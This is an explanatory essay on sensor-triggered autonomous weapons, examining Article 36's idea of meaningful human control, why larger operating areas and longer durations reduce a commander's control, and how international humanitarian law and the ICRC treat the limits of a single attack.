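# Area, duration and human control over autonomous weapons

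## What are sensor-triggered weapons, and what is meaningful human control?

Once someone activates a sensor-triggered weapon, it applies force when its sensors detect a match with a stored description of a target. No person assesses the match before the weapon strikes. Armed forces have used such weapons for more than a century. These weapons include landmines, naval mines and missile defences, as well as the newer drones that diplomats and campaigners call autonomous weapons.

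Much of the debate about sensor-triggered weapons concerns how much the person who launches one knows about what it will hit. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on policy and legal controls on weapons, has pressed this issue since 2013, using the term "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, its managing director, argues that a commander has less control as the weapon operates over a larger area and for longer.

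### Sensing, analysis and force

Moyes set out the basic model in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36. Sensors produce data about the weapon's surroundings, and a machine compares those data with certain conditions. If the data meet the conditions, the weapon applies force at that time and place. This happens inside what Moyes calls an "envelope" of time and space in which no human takes part.

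A commander who orders artillery fire believes that a target is at a certain place and decides to strike that place at a certain time. Moyes calls this applying force to a "where and when". The commander may be wrong about the target, the shell may fall short and a computer may do the aiming, but a person has still chosen the time and place. A sensor-triggered weapon instead applies force to a "what". Its user chooses a type of target, and the weapon strikes whenever and wherever its sensors detect something that resembles that type closely enough. Militaries value such weapons because they can attack targets whose position is unknown, cover an area for hours or years, and react faster than a person could.

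Governments disagree about which sensor-triggered weapons to call "autonomous". Some reserve the word for complex systems and call simpler ones "automatic", arguing that simple systems behave more predictably. Germany once proposed limiting the term to machines that work out how to reach a goal without referring to a pre-defined set of goals. The US Department of Defense defines it much more broadly, as any weapon that can choose and attack targets after activation with no more input from an operator. This definition arguably covers landmines. Moyes does not separate automatic from autonomous weapons, because both go through the same three steps, though he accepts that differences in predictability matter.

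A drone whose operator picks the target is not a sensor-triggered weapon, even if machine vision steers it through the last seconds of flight. One example is Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, which can circle over an area before it dives on a target. Staff at a ground station select the target and send its coordinates and picture to the drone, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

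Software that recommends targets is also distinct from sensor-triggered weapons. It sifts data and proposes people or objects to attack, and a person then decides, perhaps very hastily, whether to strike. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called in March 2026 for states to stop using such software until international rules exist. They see both technologies as a threat to human decision-making, but they propose different remedies for the software, such as a right for people to keep their personal data out of it.

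### What a target profile captures

A weapon's target profile is the stored set of sensor conditions under which it will apply force. The profile can include only what the sensors register. Many landmines respond to weight, some anti-tank munitions to the shape of a heat source, and some torpedoes to sound.

The pressure-triggered anti-personnel mine has about the simplest profile possible. A weight of more than about 10 kilograms on its plate compresses a spring and sets off the charge. Treaties define an anti-personnel mine by its design purpose, which is to explode when a person comes near or touches it. But this mechanism responds only to weight, so a farmer, a cow or a truck can set it off as easily as an enemy soldier. The Article 36 paper describes a profile as "always only an approximation of intent". An anti-vehicle mine in Moyes's illustration needs 150 kilograms, so most people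 on foot would not set it off, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a bus.

Some approximations are much better than others. Few objects would match a profile tuned to the sound of one particular warship. Moyes imagines a cruder profile, for a weapon that homes in on the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander sends it against armoured vehicles in an area with civilian traffic. If the weapon has one shot, its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. With three armoured vehicles and twelve civilian cars, and equal odds of encountering each, the chance is one in five. A designer can narrow the profile, but the weapon will then miss real targets with unusual signatures.

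Machine learning makes it harder to check how well a weapon distinguishes its intended targets from other objects. A system trained on thousands of images may respond to features its developers cannot identify, and the objects it mistakes for targets may look nothing like them to a person. A commander can still learn from tests what tends to trigger the weapon, if the tests included objects other than the intended targets.

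### Existing weapons compared

How much a poor fit matters depends on what else is in the area where the weapon operates and how long it operates there. Existing weapons vary widely in both respects.

| Weapon | Target profile | Area | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Weight above about 10 kg | One spot of ground | Often years, until something triggers it or someone clears it |
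| Naval mine | A ship's touch, or its magnetic, acoustic or pressure signature | The water around the mine | Open-ended for many moored mines; a 1907 treaty allows drifting contact mines one hour after their layer loses control of them |
| Missile defence, such as Germany's MANTIS | Signature of an incoming projectile | Airspace around the defended site | As long as the crew leaves it on |
| Sensor-fuzed anti-tank munition | Heat shape of a vehicle | A few hectares | A few seconds |
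| Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition | Emissions of an enemy radar | The area that its users assign | Up to nine hours |
| V2U, a Russian drone of 2025 | Unpublished; onboard AI software selects the target | Unpublished | Up to one hour of flight at 60 km/h |
| Molniya, a Russian drone, as Ukrainian officials describe a strike of July 2026 | Objects such as propane tanks | A petrol station chosen in advance | Final part of the flight; no figure published |

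Moyes spoke of a few hectares and a few seconds in a podcast that Article 36 recorded in March 2021. He was describing current systems that scan a patch of ground, and evidently had sensor-fuzed munitions in mind. In the same conversation, his colleague Elizabeth Minor described missile defences as systems that users turn on for a short time.

The hours in the table for the Harpy NG and the V2U are flight times, so they only set an upper limit on the duration of operation. Control depends on the area and duration of operation, meaning the space and time within which the weapon may sense, match and strike unaided, and its users can set both well below what the airframe could manage. A weapon that flies sixty kilometres could search the whole route or only one field at the end of it. A small area can also go with a long duration, as with a landmine, which covers almost no ground but may wait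 there for decades. The Harpy NG can fly for hours but has a fairly selective target profile, although a radar emission carries no information about who is standing beside the radar.

Reports about the newest drones need more caution. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in the V2U. It bases this on the drones' behaviour in combat and on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted drones, which found enough computing power on board for the task and no communication parts that would let an operator control them. Yet Militarnyi's *‘Dronefall’ has reached the latest Russian V2U drones*, the source of the speed and endurance figures above, lists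 a two-way LTE channel, the kind of data link mobile phones use. An operator might watch or steer through such a link. The published accounts do not explain the discrepancy. Russia may build the drone in several versions, or the link may carry something other than commands.

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. By their account, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and close to it the drone's software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way. The investigators found no antenna, and they could read the unencrypted computer on board, including code that showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack.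 Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and notes that Kramer's article does not show the fatal drone's wreckage. Reporters saw and photographed the computers of two others. The evidence is substantial, but it comes mostly from one side in the war. If this account is right, the strike lies between Moyes's two categories, because people chose the place and a machine chose the object within it.

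An earlier Ukrainian test went much further, if its maker's account is true. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that two Russian soldiers died. A target profile that broad hardly separates targets from anything else, so any protection civilians had must have come almost entirely from the choice of where and when to send the drones.

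### The legal rules and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful. All three rules bind people, so when a machine runs a process such as withholding fire from a certain heat pattern, a commander has to foresee the results. The rules also apply to each attack separately, so it matters how much action a single "attack" can include.

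States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines, through separate protocols. Its parties first held informal talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2014, and since 2017 state delegations have continued the discussions in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Both the parties and the group decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text that nearly all the others want, while a state with doubts can let one pass by staying silent. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, gave 16 to 20 November 2026 as the dates for deliberations in Geneva on what could form the basis of an instrument on LAWS.

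### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013, when Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy, argued for a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. The organisation had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots a year earlier, and now presented that ban as part of the wider obligation. That November, Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked what constitutes meaningful human control "over individual attacks".

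Other people soon dropped the last three words. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that the shortened phrase could refer to control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, and urged people who used it to say which they meant. An army that tests a weapon thoroughly and writes strict rules for its use has a good deal of control over the system, but may still have nobody who judges a given attack.

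Moyes gave the idea its fullest form in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper that Article 36 issued for a CCW meeting in April 2016. He starts from two premises:

1. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
2. A person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

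It follows that humans must have some control and that it must be more than nominal. The premises do not establish how much control is needed, and the first is a common opinion that a sceptic could ask Moyes to defend. He admits that "meaningful" is vague, but thinks "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spell out what they require. He offers the phrase "meaningful human control" as a way to organise that discussion.

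The paper then names four elements of control. The first is predictable, reliable and transparent technology, meaning that the weapon responds as its users expect, rarely fails, avoids harmful results when it does fail, and works in a way they can understand. The second is accurate information for the user about the outcome the commander seeks or wishes to avoid, the weapon itself (such as its target profile and the size of its blast), and the context of use, which includes the people, objects and circumstances present where and when it may strike. The third is timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention, because information becomes outdated and someone may need to stop a weapon that operates for a long time. The fourth is accountability, which extends beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

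Each element contributes to overall control, and a weapon can do well on one and badly on the rest. Almost any soldier can understand a pressure plate, so a landmine does fairly well on transparency. But whoever lays it cannot know who will walk there in ten years' time, and an ordinary mine has no means of recall. Moyes brings in area and duration through the context of use, since he holds that a commander's understanding of the context depends directly on both. The 2016 paper sets no figure for either and leaves open how much control is enough.

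Article 36 wants to ban only some sensor-triggered weapons. In its podcast, Moyes and Minor proposed prohibiting those that target people and those that nobody can use with meaningful human control. They proposed obligations on how militaries use the rest, which would include most missile defences.

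## Why would a larger area and a longer time leave a commander with less control?

Moyes traces the loss of control to a loss of foresight. In Article 36's 2016 paper he treats control as a way of carrying out a commander's intent, which includes avoiding harm that the commander does not want. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A commander controls a weapon to the extent that its effects match the commander's intent.
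2. Nobody chooses the exact time and place of a sensor-triggered strike, so the commander has to forecast, before activation, what the weapon will do.
3. The forecast depends on how the weapon responds to its surroundings, so the commander needs to know which people and objects it will meet.
4. Commanders know less about what a weapon will meet if it operates over a larger area or for longer.
5. Therefore, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer operation leaves the commander with less control.

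Much of the argument depends on step 3. Moyes regards predictability as partly a property of the weapon, but more fundamentally of the weapon and its environment together. Testing the weapon alone is therefore not enough to make the forecast. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* includes the same link in its framework, in which awareness of the situation and control over the context together make prediction possible.

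A larger area and a longer time reduce a commander's control for different reasons. An army has a limited number of drones, patrols and analysts, so if it spreads them over more ground, it will know each part in less detail. Over time, people and objects may enter or leave the area unpredictably, and the information gathered before launch goes out of date. The commander's aim may also change, for instance because a ceasefire begins. The weapon could then hit something the commander wanted hit at launch but no longer does.

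The condition about equal complexity matters because land, sea and air differ so much. Moyes accepts that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land. He does not define complexity, but *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists four factors that can be used to assess it: how predictable a place is, how well the weapon's users can observe it, whether they can control who enters, and whether an adversary will interfere. A navy can watch open water by radar and warn civilian ships to stay out, but few armies could do the equivalent in a city district.

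### How much of this is logic?

Moyes writes that greater area and time "necessarily" mean less control, and that this "follows logically". Roff and Moyes are more cautious in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the same 2016 meeting, where they write that a wider area and a longer period will "likely reduce" a commander's ability to predict outcomes. Boulanin and colleagues are also more cautious, and expect the same "generally", depending on the weapon and the environment.

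Part of the claim follows from logic alone. If a small area lies inside a larger one, any mistaken strike that could happen in the first could also happen in the second. The chance of at least one mistake therefore cannot fall when the area grows, provided that the weapon, its ammunition and the commander's knowledge of each square kilometre stay the same. The same is true of time. But only evidence can show whether that knowledge stays the same or, as claimed in step 4, decreases. An army that sent a hundred times as many drones to watch a hundred times as much ground might know it equally well.

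In one respect, a larger area can serve the commander's intent better. If the commander knows only that an enemy radar is somewhere within 100 square kilometres, a weapon confined to a single square kilometre will probably miss it. A wider search raises the chance of the wanted strike, but also the chance of unwanted ones. Step 1 includes both making the wanted strike and avoiding unwanted ones in the commander's intent, with no method for weighing them against each other, so the argument works best where the main worry is hitting the wrong thing.

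### An invented example

The figures below are invented to illustrate how fast the effect can grow. Suppose that civilian vehicles matching a weapon's target profile appear at a steady 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, independently of one another, and that the weapon strikes every one. The expected number of wrong matches, n, is 0.02 × area × hours, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−n. Suppose also that the commander surveys the area just before launch, and that changes large enough to invalidate the survey occur at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The chance that the survey is still valid after t hours is e^(−0.1t).

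| Area | Duration | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one | Chance that the survey still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 0.5 hours | 0.01 | About 1% | 95% |
| 5 km² | 2 hours | 0.2 | 18% | 82% |
| 100 km² | 10 hours | 20 | Nearly 100% | 37% |

The expected number of wrong matches is proportional to area multiplied by duration. The largest operation covers 100 times the ground of the smallest for 20 times as long, so it produces 2,000 times as many wrong matches. The example favours the largest operation, because it assumes that the scene changes no faster over 100 square kilometres than over one. The condition that environments be equally complex matters because the rate of wrong matches depends on the environment. In a stretch of sea where matching civilian craft are a thousand times rarer, 100 square kilometres over ten hours would give an expected 0.02 wrong matches and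 a 2% chance of any, far lower than for five square kilometres of this land over two hours.

The commander of the largest operation can still forecast the total number of wrong strikes fairly well. If 20 are expected, the actual number will usually fall between about 11 and 29. But the commander cannot predict which vehicles the weapon will hit, on which roads, or who will be standing beside them. Someone who thinks that a good forecast of the total amounts to control could reject Moyes's conclusion here. Whether single strikes or totals matter legally is a separate question. Even the total is predictable only because vehicles in the example arrive independently and at a steady rate. In a real war, a single column of refugees could make the forecast wrong.

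Article 36's 2019 paper also discusses quantities other than area and duration. One is the number of strikes, since each strike is another chance for a false match. If the weapon in the example carried a single warhead, it could make at most one wrong strike, even in the largest operation. Another is the power of each strike. A commander who does not know where a large warhead will explode has to know who might be within its blast radius at every point where it could. That requires much more information than a weapon that fires one small projectile would.

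The 2019 paper also calls for human judgement to come close in time to the weapon's operation. A limit on duration alone would not ensure this, because a short operation in a small area can still rely on outdated information if the weapon starts late. In the example, the survey has a 52% chance of still being valid at the end of a half-hour operation that begins six hours after it, compared with 95% if the operation begins at once.

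### Can surveillance, software or planning make up the loss?

The table assumes that the commander stops learning once the weapon is active. In practice, a drone could keep watching, and an operator could recall the weapon when a bus turns into the road. If someone surveyed the area again every half hour and could stop the weapon, the chance that the latest survey still held would never fall below 95%, however long the operation lasted. Moyes accepts much of this. He includes timely intervention among his four elements of control, and counts recall, re-tasking and self-deactivation as ways to limit duration. Good supervision is consistent with his argument because the duration that matters is how long the commander relies on old information, and supervision shortens it.

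Supervision may fail when the commander needs it most, because an adversary can jam the link. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes weapons whose makers add autonomy so that a mission can continue after the operator loses contact. These weapons therefore start to act unaided just when the operator can no longer recall them. The same paper notes that current systems with autonomy in the "last mile" do not search vast unbounded areas, so the largest operation in the table does not represent ordinary practice. For cyber weapons, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores prediction and override as separate parts of human control, and gives only half marks for an abort command that depends on a channel which may be unavailable. The same discount seems sensible for drones. A weapon can deactivate itself without a link, but a timer does this at a set time, regardless of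 the bus.

People are also poor at monitoring machines that usually work. Boulanin and colleagues review research which found that operators watch a system less closely the more reliable they believe it is, and struggle to understand a situation quickly when they suddenly have to take over. Boulanin and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb from robotics research by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that a safe team needs one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. Few armies would buy autonomous drones that required so many people, because much of the appeal of such drones is that they need fewer operators.

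Another proposal is for the software to recognise things it must not hit, such as ambulances, and hold fire. Moyes argued in 2019 that software relying on an encoded picture of an ambulance will miss vehicles whose markings are obscured or absent. He also argued that civilians should not have to look protected to a sensor, because the law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. He added that two interacting sets of profiles are harder to predict than one, and that commanders may come to use force in places they know little about because they trust the software to avoid protected people and objects.

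These replies vary in strength. A filter that can only withhold fire cannot by itself add wrong strikes, so the unpredictability it adds is mostly about whether the weapon will hit its real targets. The worry that commanders would use force more freely is plausible, but Moyes offers no data for it. His better point is that the filter does not remove the effect of area and time. A filter that spared nine in ten of the civilian vehicles in the example would cut the expected wrong matches in the largest operation from 20 to two, but the chance of at least one would still be 86%. Moyes accepts that some filters could work well, such as one that stops a ship's missile defence from firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. He suggests that commanders should treat any such feature as extra protection and leave it out when they estimate civilian harm.

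In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders make their judgements before the mission, because some operations are too fast for people to follow and others too slow to hold their attention. She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander rehearses the mission with lawyers, technical experts and simulation specialists, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones, and then signs an "advance control directive". It describes the weapon, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and appetite for risk, and who is responsible for what. Once out of contact, the weapon compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and follows the authorised course.

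Such a document could improve step 2 of the argument, because a commander who has rehearsed a mission many times should forecast it better. It would also make it harder for anyone to deny responsibility afterwards. But it covers only changes that the planners foresaw, and others are more likely over a larger area and a longer time. The weapon also has to recognise from sensor data which scenario it is in, so the problem of imperfect profiles applies to scenarios too. And a signed directive does not change when the commander changes their mind. Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her analogy with medical directives, citing extensive evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, since illness changes quickly and patients cannot foresee every turn. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be confined to a few functions and will not depart from what was agreed. That confinement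 might well include limits on area and duration, and the directive would then be a way of applying Moyes's argument.

The objection from precision can accept the whole argument and still deny that the loss of control is decisive. Britain told the Geneva talks in March 2019 that new technology could help with humanitarian concerns about explosive weapons in populated areas, through better information, lower yields and more precise strikes. An artillery barrage on coordinates that a commander chose might kill more civilians than a small drone that picks its own target. Moyes accepts that Britain may be right about the technology, but replies that states have set no clear limits on how much explosive force a sensor-triggered weapon may use. This does not fully answer the objection, because if such weapons did harm fewer civilians than the realistic alternative, a commander could have less control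 and a better result. Moyes's conclusion would still be true, but a defender of strict limits would need a further reason to value control, such as his premise that most people find force without any human control unacceptable.

Boulanin and colleagues combine several of these remedies in a scheme with three kinds of control: limits on the weapon's parameters (target type, area, duration, warhead effects and fail-safe mechanisms), controls on the environment (such as barriers and exclusion zones), and supervision. When one kind is weak, another needs to be stronger. A weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, tighter limits on area, and fail-safe mechanisms. If jamming is likely, its users should rely less on supervision and more on limits set before launch. After working through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with invited experts, they concluded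 that no single combination suits every situation. They also doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most combat, because the surroundings change too much.

### Landmines and the Patriot

Landmines show the effect of time almost on its own, because a mine stays in one place while the people who cross that ground change. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) notes that mines laid against enemy forces can still kill or injure civilians decades later. Many victims are harmed when they return home long after the fighting, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads*.

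Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,279 people in 2024, and civilians made up 90% of the recorded casualties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). In preliminary figures for 2025, the civilian share was above 90%, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *New Data Shows Thousands of Civilians Killed and Injured by Landmines*. These totals include shells and bomblets that failed to explode when they should have, which is a different problem from a weapon waiting too long for a target. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) leaves the breakdown by type of device to later publications.

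Armies have tried to control the surroundings of mines with fences, warning signs and patrols. Moyes notes that fences decay and that the soldiers who watch them may have to flee, so this control also weakens with time. Boulanin and colleagues judge that such measures failed to reduce the risk to civilians. Mines are therefore good evidence that a longer duration reduces control, but they are an extreme case because they have a crude target profile, cannot be recalled and last for years. They do not show how much control a commander loses when a selective drone searches for two hours instead of one.

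Unlike mines, the Patriot, an American air-defence system, guarded a bounded airspace while a crew monitored it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that Raytheon, its maker, describes the system as automated with a human override. Yet during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the systems had mistaken both aircraft for enemy missiles. American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in that phase of the war, and the other nine succeeded against ballistic missiles.

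According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Michael Vane, the general then in charge of the US Army's air-defence artillery, worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and an "unwarranted trust in automation", and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. In his report *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at that laboratory, blames a complex mix of human and machine failures.

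This is consistent with Moyes, who compares larger operations with smaller ones and does not claim that small ones are safe. But it is evidence against relying on a boundary and a supervisor alone. A tight boundary could not prevent the error as long as friendly aircraft flew through the defended airspace and the system could mistake them for missiles. The length of the operation also made the crews' job harder, in a way that the 2016 paper does not discuss. Boulanin and colleagues relay Hawley's account of a Patriot commander who asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A longer operation may wear down the supervisor who is supposed to compensate for its length.

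## Does the law of war already limit how wide and long one attack can be?

International humanitarian law has no general rule on how large an area a sensor-triggered weapon may cover or how long it may operate. A commander does not break the law merely by losing some control over a weapon. Moyes argues that the existing rules still imply some limit, because they require people to judge each attack, and nobody can judge an attack that has no boundaries. Other lawyers think the rules leave commanders to decide the area and duration.

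### The argument from Additional Protocol I

Moyes relies mainly on Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. His reasoning in Article 36's 2016 paper runs roughly as follows:

1. Article 57 of the treaty, which sets out the rule of precautions, places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and these are people.
2. Article 51 requires them to direct the attack at a specific military objective and to judge whether it is proportionate.
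3. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time.
4. A person therefore has to judge a specific objective in particular circumstances, and needs enough control to act on that judgement.
5. So a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

Moyes would not be satisfied by programming the judgement into the weapon, however well the software worked, because he thinks the legal duty belongs to people. His argument therefore does not depend on what machines can recognise. For the same reason, it largely avoids the criticism in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023), which challenges objections that rest on the weapon not being human, such as its inability to feel compassion.

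The five steps do not include a limit on how big an attack can be. Moyes accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, and infers only that the attack needs some boundary in space, time or concept. He does not define a conceptual boundary, but a single objective shared by the strikes would presumably be one.

### How one approval could cover too much

Military planners distinguish the tactical level of local fighting from the operational and strategic levels above it. Moyes fears that autonomy will broaden what counts as "an attack" from the tactical level towards the higher levels. A commander might then approve a large operation based on its broad expected results, even though it contained individual actions that would be unlawful.

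Suppose a commander approves ten strikes as one attack. Nine would destroy valuable missile launchers on empty ground, and the tenth would destroy an old supply truck next to a full bus. The deaths on the bus might not look excessive compared with the value of all ten targets, but they would look excessive compared with the value of the truck alone. The commander could therefore approve the tenth strike as part of the larger attack but not on its own.

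Additional Protocol I already partly limits how wide one attack can be. It forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. Article 36's 2019 paper proposes a broader principle, that commanders should not treat distinct objectives as one, wherever they are.

In Moyes's main example, a weapon strikes the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. If the group is in a fairly compact area that the commander knows, one legal judgement might reasonably cover all the strikes. But if the same vehicles are scattered over a wider and wider area, at some point the commander knows too little for a reasonable legal assessment, even though the weapon, its target profile and the number of targets have not changed. For example, if ten vehicles are on one stretch of road, the commander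 can find out who lives beside it and what else is driving there. If they are spread among thirty villages, the commander may know little about most of the places where the weapon could strike.

The example raises the legal questions of whether the scattered vehicles are still one "specific military objective" and whether the strikes on them are still one "attack". Moyes admits that "the law alone does not provide an answer" to either. This weakens his argument, because he has shown that an attack needs a boundary but not where the boundary lies, so a government could accept all five steps and still approve a very wide operation. He concludes that states should settle the matter together.

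### What the Red Cross derives from the same rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a formal role in promoting IHL, finds more limits in the existing rules. According to Article 36, the ICRC told the Geneva talks in March 2019 that combatants' legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time" to the strike. Any planning assumptions behind those assessments must stay valid until the strike happens. At the same session, the ICRC said that existing rules already limit autonomy to some degree but "do not provide all the answers". It made its ethical case separately, in its *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2019).

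The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) gives a much fuller account. The ICRC proposes that a weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a person or object, and that every such attack begins when someone activates the weapon. Whoever activates it must therefore assess in advance all the strikes that could occur, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, including the effect of reasonably foreseeable changes in the surroundings. The ICRC concludes that this is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its environment.

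Moyes and the ICRC thus count attacks differently. Moyes would let one attack include several strikes but require a new human judgement before the next attack. The ICRC would let one activation begin many attacks, as long as the user had assessed all of them beforehand. Under the ICRC's approach, a commander gains little by calling a whole operation one attack. But people would then make their legal assessments before anyone knows what the weapon will strike. In 2019 the ICRC said that combatants must be able to make these assessments "during the operation of the weapon system". The 2025 paper keeps part of this idea by calling for updated information during an attack where feasible and for weapons that a user can monitor and deactivate.

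Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that when judging proportionality, the military advantage of an attack must be assessed "as a whole". The ICRC replies that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Several strikes count together only if they are suitably related, for example if they destroy the radars of one air-defence system. In the invented case above, the nine launchers might form a single objective, but the truck would need some real connection to them to be part of it.

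The ICRC's view also implies that a good forecast of the total number of wrong strikes is not enough. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to send a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. A commander who correctly forecast 20 strikes on civilian vehicles would therefore have shown that the attack was unlawful. The ICRC asks users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. Read literally, this requirement would rule out any weapon with even a 1% chance of error. But the ICRC also speaks of a "reasonable degree of certainty", so it seems to want careful foresight rather than a guarantee.

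It also concludes that a timer or other technical safeguard does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions, and that this duty may require the commander to use a different weapon if that would allow someone to intervene and spare civilians.

The ICRC recommends that a new treaty restrict the area, duration and number of strikes of an attack with autonomous weapons, and confine these weapons to places without civilians. It regards these limits as grounded in current law and thinks that rigorous national reviews should already produce many of them, but it does not claim that current law contains specific limits on area and duration. It also acknowledges that states disagree about what current law requires.

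### When does an attack begin?

Part of the disagreement is about when an attack starts. In *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy, Brehm (2017) compares two readings. The first draws on the drafters of Additional Protocol I, who reportedly thought that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person. If a drone directly endangers a person each time it selects a target, every selection is a new attack that needs its own human control, which leaves little or no room for autonomous weapons. On the second reading, the attack starts when the weapon is activated and is directed at everything that might match the target profile. This leaves more room, but Brehm doubts that a commander could comply with the law if the profile were broad, the area wide and the operation long.

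Brehm concludes that people must set suitable bounds in space and time for each attack, and must exercise control continuously or at least frequently and periodically. This is more demanding than a single assessment at activation. One reason she gives, which applies especially to long operations, is that the applicable law can change while the weapon is running. If an army gains enough control over an area to arrest people there, the stricter rules of law enforcement may replace those of combat, and someone has to notice this and adapt the operation.

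Some scholars would go further and have a person choose the targets by default, with exceptions only for uses that states had agreed on, such as defence against incoming missiles. They doubt that limits on area and duration are enough unless they are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person. Britain's experience with its Brimstone missile gives this view some support. The missile can search for targets within an area that its operator sets. The first version worked only this way, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for laser guidance that would let a person select the target. But rules of engagement reflect policy as well as law, so this is evidence of military caution and does not establish a legal limit.

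### The case that existing law is enough

Lawyers who reject a separate requirement of human control can point to the treaty's definition of attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not specify how many acts one attack may include or how far apart they may be. Brehm herself reports that most commentators accept that an attack can consist of a series of engagements. A bombing raid on an airfield may involve dozens of bombs, and few people would demand a separate legal decision for each bomb. A drone that strikes several vehicles in one search need not be very different.

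Their second point is that an attack's lawfulness depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, not on how the attack turned out. Commanders have always acted on incomplete knowledge. A larger area may leave them knowing less, but that makes an attack unlawful only if they should have foreseen unlawful harm or could feasibly have found out more. The ICRC accepts this test but stresses the duty to gather information, so ignorance would be a weak defence for a commander who had a drone available and did not send it to look.

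Third, human control may be only a means of complying with the law. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, observes that IHL does not prescribe any type or degree of human intervention. People must be able to intervene enough to meet their ordinary obligations. The amount needed depends on the operation, and McFarland suggests treating it as a matter of managing risk. He notes that states tolerate missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines left unsupervised for long periods. An autonomous weapon might make intervention less necessary, or less possible, without making an unlawful result more likely.

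Jensen's *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020) rejects a requirement for human judgment, as its title indicates. His *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) finds a "complete lack of consensus" among states on whether the law requires human control, and regards the debate as a distraction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

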